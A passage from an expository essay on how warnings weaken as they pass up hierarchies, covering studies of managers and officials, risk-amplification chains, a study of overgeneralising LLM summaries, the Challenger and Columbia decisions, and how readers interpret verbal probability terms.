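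If the manager's messages always arrive, he will report that the pump is sound whether or not it is, and the executive will ignore him. If enough messages are lost, the executive can no longer take silence as proof that the pump is cracked, so she responds to it with an inspection. A manager with a cracked pump is then happy to stay silent, and any all-clear that arrives is true. An intermediary who withheld messages at random could have the same effect, though a company would find it hard to make that a formal duty. Ambrus and colleagues also give a condition under which every equilibrium has the same outcome as a pure-strategy one, so the simpler results always hold.

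### What middle managers passed up in one company

In 1986 the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz argued that the more superiors managers have, the more proposals they should send up, since somebody else will catch their mistakes. Organisational psychologists expected managers in tall hierarchies to send up fewer, because they would fear criticism or feel that they had no control over what happened next.

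*Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) tested these predictions at a European consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees. From 2006 to 2008, employees could use a website to submit ideas for improving products and processes, and a middle manager assessed each one. The manager and local colleagues could pursue an idea that was useful locally. If an idea looked useful to the wider business, the manager passed it to superiors, who judged it again. Ideas that the manager considered irrelevant were not assessed again.

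Across 9,765 assessments, managers in business units with steeper hierarchies passed fewer ideas up. One additional manager at a unit's second-highest level was associated with roughly 10 percent fewer ideas being passed up, after allowing for the idea's subject and length, the unit's size, and several characteristics of the manager and the employee. Steepness had no visible effect on how many ideas the same managers judged locally useful, so they don't seem to have been harsher judges in general. The company had only three main business units, so other differences between them could account for some of the gap.

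Reitzig and Maciejovsky then tried to separate the psychologists' two explanations in a laboratory. Sixty students played employees with either one or two superiors. In each round they saw ten ideas, five of which were worth pursuing, and could pay to learn more about an idea's quality before deciding whether to send it to a superior. To represent fear of criticism, some students lost 400 units of experimental money for each bad idea they sent. Others paid 200 units for every idea, good or bad, to represent the trouble of answering superiors' questions about something they no longer controlled.

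Adding a second superior reduced the number of ideas passed upward by about two out of ten when every idea carried a charge, but by about 0.1 when only mistakes were penalised. These figures depend on the charges the researchers chose, and a fee only roughly represents feeling powerless. The result is consistent with what managers told Chernov's team, that employees keep quiet because they expect nothing to happen.

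The study was about suggestions, which offer a benefit and seldom blame anyone. A warning can bring both extra work and blame, so the loss might be larger for warnings. It might also be smaller, because a manager may feel less free to ignore a report that someone could die than an idea for new packaging.

### What officials knew in one government

*Hierarchy and Information* (Rogger and Somani, 2018), a World Bank study, measured what officials knew at different levels of the Ethiopian government. In 2016 interviewers asked 1,831 officials in 382 federal, regional and district organisations to recall basic facts about the places they served, such as a district's population or the number of children in its primary schools. The researchers compared the answers with the census and other official data.

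Forty-nine percent of the officials made errors of at least half the true figure, and 62 percent did so on subjects that were their main responsibility, such as schools for education officials. Rogger and Somani put the first figure at over 50 percent in the 2023 journal version. Only about one in five estimates of a district's population came within 20 percent of the census. If officials had allocated money equally per person using their own population estimates, a district near the top of the range of errors would have received 30 percent more than its real population justified.

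These errors did not lean strongly in one direction. About 40 percent were underestimates and the rest were overestimates. This is to be expected with population figures, which nobody has much reason to hide, but people might be embarrassed to report a cracked pump.

Managers were about as accurate as their own staff, but district officials were closer to the truth than regional and federal officials by a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the errors were spread). Rogger and Somani think this is because district officials make day-to-day decisions that the central government can't overrule, so they have more reason to find out the facts. They prefer this explanation to the possibility that more information is lost between organisations than within them. Where a district office did little to monitor its own work, its officials were no better informed than those at the centre.

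People at the top may lack information because they never looked for it, rather than because intermediaries removed it. The study measured what people knew at each level but did not track any fact as it was passed up, so it can't show how much information was lost at each handover.

It did test a remedy, by giving a random selection of officials a briefing that contained the facts in question and looked like an ordinary government circular. Their errors were 0.28 of a standard deviation smaller than those of officials who received no briefing. All the improvement came from organisations with below-average management, presumably because officials in better-run ones had already found out what they needed. In the dam example, a one-page note giving the likelihood and the deadline might help most where the usual reporting works worst.

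### When a chain amplifies a warning

Passing information from person to person can also make a hazard sound worse. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, set up 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six articles for and against triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information.

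In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the second person and 3, all distorted, reached the last. Across the chains, losses were heaviest at the start and then settled at about 20 percent per handover, the same rate as in this section's opening calculation. The type of information made no clear difference to how long it lasted.

Statements about harm faded more slowly than reassuring ones. According to the curves the researchers fitted, about 24 percent of the statements about harm remained by the tenth person, but only 11 percent of the reassuring ones. The surviving accounts were shorter and less accurate than the articles, and more alarming overall.

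Moussaïd and colleagues found that people adjusted a message to suit their own view, and that the message then changed the next person's view. They estimated that listeners moved about 45 percent of the way from their starting opinion towards the one they heard. On a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (extremely dangerous), someone who starts at 0.2 and hears a message at 0.8 ends up at 0.47, and will probably pass on a milder message than they heard. In computer simulations, groups of like-minded people pulled a message back towards their initial belief, even when the original message contradicted it.

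In the simulations that matched the experiment, people started with an average view of 0.65, meaning they were already fairly worried. The same process would weaken a warning among managers who are confident that their plant is safe. The participants also had nothing to lose by sounding alarmed, because they were not reporting to a superior and would not have had to pay for a remedy or explain why they had allowed the problem to arise.

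In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran 14 chains of eight people who wrote messages about either nuclear energy or food additives. The first person in each chain read articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. The share of negative statements grew along the nuclear chains but did not grow significantly along the food additive chains. The difference between the two trends was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives only modest support to the idea that dread speeds up amplification. People who knew more about the subject beforehand passed on messages that were less negative.

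Jagiello and Hills also tested whether seeing the original articles would correct the drift. The sixth person in some chains received the first person's articles along with the latest message. These people distorted 20 percent of statements, compared with 61 percent for those who saw only the message. In the nuclear chains, however, their messages were not significantly less negative. An executive who receives the engineer's memo attached to a summary may therefore get the facts right and still adopt the summary's tone. The experiment tested this only with alarming messages, but a reassuring summary might have a similar effect.

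Reassurance can also spread further than warnings. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, participants in a network could send their neighbours "safe" or "danger" signals about a possible disaster. When the disaster was real, false "safe" signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but the warnings spread further in later rounds, after participants had gained some experience. An organisation may never gain such experience with a rare disaster.

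A warning is likely to weaken as it is passed along if the people passing it on start out confident, answer to one another and would bear the burden of acting on it. It is more likely to be amplified if they start out worried, know little about the subject and lose nothing by repeating it. Most companies and ministries are closer to the first set of conditions, although news of a hazard may become more alarming as staff discuss it among themselves and less alarming once it enters formal reports. Detail is lost whether the warning is weakened or amplified, and a frightened minister who doesn't know the likelihood, the deadline or the action requested can also make a bad decision.

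### Summaries written by language models

Some people who condense reports now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compares 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. It checks the summaries for three changes that make a finding sound broader.

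- A summary may drop a number or limit, so that a result about some patients becomes a statement about patients in general.
- It may move a result from the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one sample sounds like a standing fact.
- It may turn a description into a recommendation.

The most common change was the loss of a number or limit. Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. Specialists who summarised medical articles for a professional digest did not significantly broaden the findings. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the specialists' summaries.

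Summaries by the three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the originals, while DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't describe the models people use in late 2026. But the newer models in the test tended to do worse than the older ones, so summaries did not improve along with other abilities.

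Asking for accuracy did not help. Broad conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts, in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries when the researchers asked only for a summary, and in 80 when they also told it to avoid inaccuracies. Lowering the "temperature", which makes a model's wording less random, reduced the problem in models where the researchers could adjust it. Peters and Chin-Yee judged whether the broader claims went beyond the text, not whether they were true.

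A manager who distorts a warning when summarising it usually makes it more reassuring, but can also make it more alarming. Suppose an engineer writes that a chain held in 18 of 20 tests at low load. Summarising this as "the chain holds under load" is too reassuring. If the engineer instead writes that two of the 20 chains snapped, summarising this as "the chains snap under load" is too alarming. Both summaries omit the numbers the minister needs to estimate how likely a chain is to snap.

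## How repeated escapes turn a hazard into an accepted risk

An engineer who says the spillway chain has a one in ten chance of snapping this winter will probably look wrong by spring. Even if that figure is right every year, the chain has a 59 percent chance of lasting five winters, and each winter without a break gives the manager another reason to think the engineer exaggerated. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a fault as an ordinary risk because earlier occurrences did no harm. She developed the idea from the Challenger records, and a similar pattern preceded the loss of Columbia 17 years later.

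A harmless outcome can be very weak evidence that a risk is small. Before Challenger's last launch, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. If the chance of a loss were 1 in 100 on each flight, all 24 would still be safe 79 percent of the time. If it were 1 in 100,000, they would almost always be safe. The safe flights therefore did little to show which figure was right. The damage that engineers found on the boosters after flights was much better evidence of the risk.

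### The O-ring record

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, a primary ring to hold back the hot gas and a secondary ring in case the primary failed. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work.

In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly when it should have closed, so it pressed less tightly on the rings. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, Thiokol's engineers didn't expect this to cause serious trouble, but some of Marshall's did. In January 1979 a Marshall branch chief signed a memo calling Thiokol's view of the design "completely unacceptable". Leon Ray, whose 1977 report had recommended redesigning part of the joint as the best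 long-term fix, had actually written it. The commission found no reply to the memo.

By the end of 1982, further tests had persuaded Marshall's managers that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. NASA reclassified the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and in March 1983 it waived its rule requiring a backup. Several managers still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

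Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, they followed a five-step sequence that Vaughan found repeatedly in the records. Their response to damage from a February 1984 flight illustrates the steps.

1. Signal of danger: engineers took the boosters apart and found that gas had eaten into the primary rings of two joints.
2. Official acknowledgement: Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall entered the erosion in its problem-tracking system.
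3. Review of the evidence: Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed in a laboratory test.
4. Official acceptance: the review before the next flight approved the launch, accepting that some erosion might occur.
5. Launch: the next flight took off in April 1984 and returned safely.

Engineers now expected erosion of up to 0.090 inches, so it no longer counted as a new problem, although the margin between the predicted damage and the tested limit was less than 6 percent. Later flights brought new kinds of damage, and each time NASA found a reason to continue flying.

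| Flight | Damage | Why NASA kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas ate into primary rings in two joints | A ring had survived slightly worse damage in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | Soot got past primary rings, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time | The exposure was brief, and the secondary ring was there as a backup |
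| April 1985 | One primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas ate into the secondary ring behind it | A weak leak test had missed a bad seal, and a stronger test would catch the next one |

The flight in January 1985 was the coldest so far, with the rings at 53°F (12°C). An 18-page briefing at Marshall noted that low temperatures made gas more likely to get past a ring. By the top-level review, the briefing had shrunk to a single chart that did not mention temperature. The chart also relied on the secondary ring, two years after NASA had officially stopped counting it as a backup. The erosion in April was more than twice the maximum engineers had most recently predicted, but nobody pointed this out at the top-level review either.

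A test meant to catch faulty seals was making the damage worse. Technicians forced air between the two rings, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. The share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12 percent at a test pressure of 50 pounds per square inch to 56 percent at 100 pounds and 88 percent at 200. Thiokol and NASA knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because a weaker test could miss a faulty seal. Being able to explain the damage probably made it easier to accept.

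After the April damage, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal requirement to resolve or explain a problem before flying. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The officials above Marshall who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

Thiokol's engineers were becoming more alarmed. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly sent a memo to Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, warning of a possible catastrophe. In the Online Ethics Center's *Pre-Disaster Background*, Boisjoly recalls that his boss stamped the memo "company private" and that very few people received it. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report with "HELP!" and complained that the team working on the seals was constantly delayed.

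Yet in December Thiokol asked NASA to mark the erosion problem as closed in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the commission he did it because someone had asked him to. Marshall's director of engineering wanted old items off the list. Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

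### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared estimates of the chance that NASA would lose a shuttle and its crew on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. If p is the chance of a loss on each flight, the chance of at least one loss in 100 flights is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

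| Estimate | Chance of failure per flight | Expected failures in 100 flights | Chance of at least one in 100 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole shuttle, working engineers | 1 in 100 | 1 | 63% |
| Whole shuttle, managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Main engines, Marshall's engineers | 1 in 300 | 0.33 | 28% |
| Main engines, the manufacturer's engineers | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Main engines, NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

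By the managers' estimate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. It flew 135 missions before retiring the shuttle in 2011, and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing two or more in that many flights was 39 percent if the engineers were right, and about one in a million if the managers were.

Engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers. Those at the company that made the main engines were far more optimistic than those at Marshall. Feynman collected some of the figures in informal conversations, and he did not settle whether managers believed their own figure or produced it for outsiders. According to one NASA document, because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Of nearly 2,900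 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought that great care might bring the failure rate a little below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

Feynman also objected to officials' claim that the rings had a safety factor of three because gas had eroded them to only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. He replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all. The erosion showed that nobody fully understood what was happening in the joint, so nobody could rule out damage three times as deep on the next flight.

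### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to around 22°F (−6°C) overnight. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings too stiff to fill the gap as the booster joint opened. In a bench test the year before, an O-ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with the moving metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

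Thiokol raised the problem with Marshall in a teleconference at 5:45 that evening. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, thought the company was recommending a delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions. He later told the Rogers Commission that it was his decision not to take the matter to Aldrich.

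At a larger teleconference that began at 8:45, Lund presented Thiokol's written recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he lacked the data to do so. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April.

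Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. The most senior manager present then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers decided to recommend launching. When Thiokol rejoined the call and gave its reasons, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to prove its boosters were ready, but that evening it had tried unsuccessfully to prove they would fail.

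The flight records contained better evidence. The participants looked only at flights with damaged rings, which had taken place at 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The commission added the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage in the type of joint that later failed, compared with all four of the colder flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had done this analysis.

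At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters. They didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy said afterwards that the seals were a matter for his own level, that he and his colleagues had resolved it, and that launching broke no rule. Around 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold but now recommended launching. Lucas was outside the chain that approved launches and told nobody in it. Challenger took off at 11:38 a.m. with the joint at about 31°F (−1°C).

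Those who made the final decision included Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters. The commission found that the decision-makers did not know:

- the recent history of problems with the O-rings and the joint
- that Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F
- that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch after their managers changed position.

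The NASA officials who decided to launch Challenger also did not clearly understand that Rockwell, which built the part of the shuttle that carried the crew, was worried about ice on the launch pad. Rockwell's representatives had told them the company could not assure NASA that launching was safe, but the officials did not take this as advice to stop.

The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known everything. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would have waited until the temperature reached 53°F, though hindsight may have influenced his answer. Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers, and Reinartz and Mulloy had kept the dispute from Aldrich. Lucas heard a weakened account that left out the engineers' continuing opposition.

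### A foam strike that looked familiar

On 16 January 2003, about 80 seconds after Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Debris had struck shuttles many times before. The shuttle on flight STS-87 returned with significant damage to its heat-resistant tiles, and on STS-112, foam from the tank hit a booster. Both crews landed safely, and NASA recorded its reasons for continuing to fly.

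In its account of the flight, published by Spaceflight Now, the accident board counted three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. Bob Page, who led the group examining the launch film, made the first request on the second day of the flight. No camera on the ground had captured a clear view of the impact. Page asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew how to obtain images from the military, and Hale agreed to look into it. NASA's managers ultimately declined to request any images.

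One missed opportunity came when Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, e-mailed to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing and never received an answer. Another involved the astronaut David Brown, who had filmed the fuel tank as it fell away and sent down 35 seconds of the footage. The clip didn't show the part of the tank that had lost the foam. The board believed that Brown had more film, but nobody asked him for it.

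Managers had already decided that the strike was not a serious concern. According to a log entry made on the second day, before any analysis had begun, the work could wait until after a holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They used a computer model called Crater, which predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the thickness of a tile. They discounted this because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests, but the board estimated that the foam was 400 times larger than the debris used in those tests.

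The wing's leading edge was made of a different material, for which the engineers had test results only for ice. They reasoned that foam would do less damage because it was lighter, but the foam had made a hole in the leading edge. Hot gas entered the wing on re-entry, and the shuttle broke up on 1 February. Some of the false reassurance therefore came from the same engineers who wanted photographs.

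Staff at first classified the strike as outside NASA's previous experience. By the fifth day, they had logged a comparison with the foam from STS-112, which was of similar size but had hit a booster instead of a wing. The next day Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, told a meeting that there was "not much we can do about it". She asked for the reasons NASA had given for flying after the earlier foam losses. If those reasons were unsound, NASA would have to delay its next launch, due in about a month.

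### The engineers' doubts on a slide

When the engineers briefed managers on their results, one of Boeing's slides was headed with the claim that test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that Crater tended to predict too much damage. The strongest reason for doubt was at the bottom of the slide, which listed the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. Someone who read only the heading would have thought the model was cautious and would not have learned that the engineers had used it far outside the range of its tests.

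In *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, a web page about the slide, the data-presentation specialist Edward Tufte (2003) blames PowerPoint itself for encouraging people to present evidence in a shallow way. In its report, which Tufte quotes, the board also criticised NASA for relying on slides instead of technical papers, and observed that the slide's headings, layout and bullet sizes emphasised what managers already believed.

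The board also described how information was lost for reasons other than the layout of the slides. The engineers were demoralised and left out a slide about their need for better images. They called their analysis incomplete and uncertain, but the manager who heard the briefing thought it was rigorous. When he summarised it aloud for Ham's team, he omitted the uncertainties.

A different format might not have helped much. Karl Keller, a communications consultant who replied to Tufte, argued that the slide's unclear sentences and poor logic would have been just as bad in a Word document. Tufte had examined several thousand slides but had not tested whether people understand the same warning better in another format. During the Challenger inquiry, a year before PowerPoint went on sale, Feynman had complained about the bullet points in NASA's briefings.

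### Did managers hide the danger or stop seeing it?

The Rogers Commission thought Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves. In Vaughan's account, the managers and engineers had come to regard the damage as acceptable, so they did not think they were hiding a danger. The two accounts overlap, since the commission also found that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risks because they had "got away with it last time". A stricter duty to report would help prevent accidents if managers knew of a danger and kept quiet, but it would help much less if they sincerely reported that all was well.

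The commission's explanation best fits the night before the Challenger launch. Reinartz admitted that he chose not to inform Aldrich, and the senior officials testified that they knew nothing of Thiokol's objections. More of the evidence from earlier years favours Vaughan's explanation. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every case of O-ring erosion so far, and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The commission considered this briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight.

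The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) agreed that Marshall should have passed on the warning about the cold, but saw the underlying problem as years of poor technical decisions. It found that information about the faulty joint had reached every level of shuttle management and that nobody had suggested grounding the fleet. The committee also thought NASA's internal communications carried too much information, with little to distinguish the important from the trivial.

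Feynman found the same relaxation of standards in the main engines, which were unrelated to the O-rings. NASA had approved an engine for a given running time only if two test engines had run twice as long without failing. After turbine blades began to crack, it let blades run for as long as the earliest cracked blade had run, and later counted only a complete fracture as a failure. The Columbia case involved a different part of the shuttle and mostly different people, so the character of a few managers at Marshall is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

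Several participants, testifying in 1986, ten years before Vaughan's book appeared, described events in a way that is hard to reconcile with her account. Ebeling said he had wanted Thiokol to stop shipping boosters until it fixed the seals, and had said so to colleagues, but "not to the right people". Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, warned NASA's managers the night before the launch that he wouldn't want to explain it to a board of inquiry. Boisjoly insisted that no engineer in the room at Thiokol had spoken in favour of launching. These men did not see the danger as normal, and they believed managers had chosen to run the risk. However, Boisjoly also explained why he had been comfortable with flying at ordinary temperatures, which supports Vaughan's view of the earlier years.

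Marshall's managers objected that they had studied the joint carefully, judged it safe because full-scale test firings had succeeded, and told their superiors so, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the centre. On this account, they neither concealed a hazard nor grew used to one, because they did not believe the joint was hazardous. Ray, who had criticised the design for years, also told investigators that he felt free to phone anyone at Marshall. After the accident, Hardy conceded that the tests had been too few and too mild.

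Normalisation of deviance would also have made the managers sincerely confident, so their sincerity doesn't settle the question, and Vaughan's theory is difficult to disprove from testimony alone. The records are more useful because they show that the limits moved after each new kind of damage.

### What NASA changed after Challenger

NASA set up a safety office at headquarters in July 1986 and resumed flights in 1988 with a redesigned booster joint. The Rogers Commission had wanted the office to be independent, with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the office never gained that authority, and safety staff at NASA's centres were still funded by the programmes they were supposed to check. Congress's auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it.

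In 1996 NASA began handing shuttle operations to a single contractor, giving up tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections and losing some of its own technical expertise. A safety panel initially found that the change had created no unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another review warned that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify accepting more risk. In 2002 a task force reported that NASA still had no independent safety body with the power to stop work on a critical part of a mission, and suggested giving such a body one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch.

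NASA officials told the Columbia board that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that safety staff had said little about the foam and had often accepted serious risks without supporting analysis. It thought the pattern had returned because the conditions behind it had persisted, including tight budgets, schedule pressure and a habit of treating past success as proof of safety. The engineers who assessed the foam strike had a vague mandate and little direct contact with the managers running the flight. The board called this lack of contact the most compelling reason communication about the strike was so poor.

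## How vague wording lets a warning be read as mild

The manager who briefed Columbia's flight team left out the engineers' uncertainties after seeing a slide whose heading made their model sound cautious. A warning that reaches the decision-maker unaltered can also seem milder than the sender intended, because the wording fits several degrees of danger and the reader assumes a low one. Often the sender assumes that everyone understands "likely" in the same way, but sometimes lawyers or diplomats choose the vague word deliberately.

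### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that issued the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls answering that he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the planner, because he and his colleagues had understood the odds to be far lower.

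Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from a 20 to an 80 percent chance. About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, and a committee of agency representatives had approved it. It was the board's 29th estimate in five months, and Kent began to wonder whether the members had really agreed on any of them. The board had never put a specific likelihood in this warning, so no intermediary had removed one, and the phrase was vague enough that neither the board nor its readers noticed.

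The invasion never came, but like the safe shuttle flights before Challenger, that is weak evidence about the odds.

The minister in the dam example should pay for the repair whether "serious possibility" means 20 percent or 80. The range of readings matters more when the precaution is expensive. If a precaution costs half as much as the loss it would prevent, an official who reads the phrase as 20 percent should reject the precaution, and one who reads it as 65 percent should pay for it.

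Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that matched phrases to odds. They started with eleven phrases but dropped that version because the evidence behind most estimates could not support such fine distinctions. The final chart had five grades, including "almost certain" (about 93 percent), "probable" (about 75 percent) and "almost certainly not" (about 7 percent). They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate and wanted writers to use it without an adjective, a rule that "serious possibility" broke.

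Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted an agreed vocabulary. They liked phrases such as "may well", which let a writer hint at odds when the evidence would not support "probably". Kent considered this fudging, but he conceded their argument that many readers are poets too and won't notice a carefully graded vocabulary. Nobody was going to tell the director of central intelligence, either, that a phrase he had just written in was not on the list. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for winning over individual colleagues. A survey that Wark reported to the same readership in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement about "probable" and its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

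### What readers take "very likely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, adopted an official vocabulary of seven terms, each with a defined range of probability. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the terms as the panel defines them.

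In the study, 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60 percent of them students, read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the intended probability, and the lowest and highest values they thought could have been intended. One group saw only the words, and another could also open the panel's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the official numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

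| Term | Official meaning | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, people interpreted the terms as closer to the middle of the scale, and the typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70 percent. Access to the table helped only a little. Even when the sentence included the official range, 41 percent of best estimates still fell outside it, down from 53 percent.

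This drift weakens some warnings and strengthens others. One sentence described an abrupt change in a major system of ocean currents as "very unlikely" this century. A reader who takes that to mean a 33 percent chance will be more worried than the scientists were. Another sentence said it was "very unlikely" that heatwaves would *not* become more frequent, and the same misreading makes that warning milder. Verbal probabilities therefore tend to understate hazards that experts consider nearly certain, but they can overstate rare disasters. Words such as "could" have no official range, so readers can interpret them even more freely.

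*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a larger study with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 usable responses. In every sample, readers took the IPCC's probability terms to mean something closer to 50 percent than intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority read "very likely" as around 70 percent, and adding numbers to the terms doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme ones. Adding numbers also made interpretations more similar across languages, which matters because nearly every government receives the reports.

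Budescu also proposed changing the definitions to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues worked out new boundaries from American responses and tested them on British and Australian ones. About 40 percent of readings matched the new definitions, compared with 26 percent for the panel's. Part of this gain may come from widening the extreme categories, which makes them easier to match but less informative.

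Different institutions also define the same words differently. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested ways of adding numbers to the terms used by US intelligence agencies, which define "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 percent. A hazard with a 15 percent chance is "very unlikely" in an intelligence report but "unlikely" in a climate report, so an official who reads both has to remember which scale applies.

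In these experiments, researchers asked members of the public for a number and did not observe anyone making a decision. Kent's planner is better evidence about officials, but he is a single case. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* suggests that legislators can also misjudge a central message of the panel's reports, though that message concerns the time left rather than the likelihood.

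### The case for using words

People have good reasons for describing odds in words rather than numbers. A precise figure can make experts seem to know more than they do, and an engineer who writes "one in ten" may have to defend it against someone who would have said one in twenty. Budescu and colleagues note that the IPCC chose words partly because its authors' estimates can differ widely, and a term such as "likely" lets them agree on a sentence. But the researchers suspect that readers often disagree more about what the word means than the IPCC's authors do about the odds.

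Researchers recommend printing a numerical range beside a word such as "likely" and adjusting the range's width to the evidence. One finding might then be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)". In one experiment, participants noticed such differences and gave narrower estimates when they saw narrower ranges. A report should also define the event, since two people can agree on the odds of a "large" change while imagining different changes.

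Even a wide range can be enough for a decision. If the dam engineer can say only that the chance of a washout is between 1 and 20 percent, the expected damage is between $5 million and $100 million, so the $2 million repair is worthwhile at either end.

### Words that General Motors told engineers to avoid

Some organisations have a financial reason to prefer mild language. In 2014 the carmaker General Motors (GM) began recalling about 2.6 million vehicles because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving. This stalled the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM had received evidence of the fault for more than a decade, and by May 2014 investigators and reporters had linked it to at least 13 deaths.

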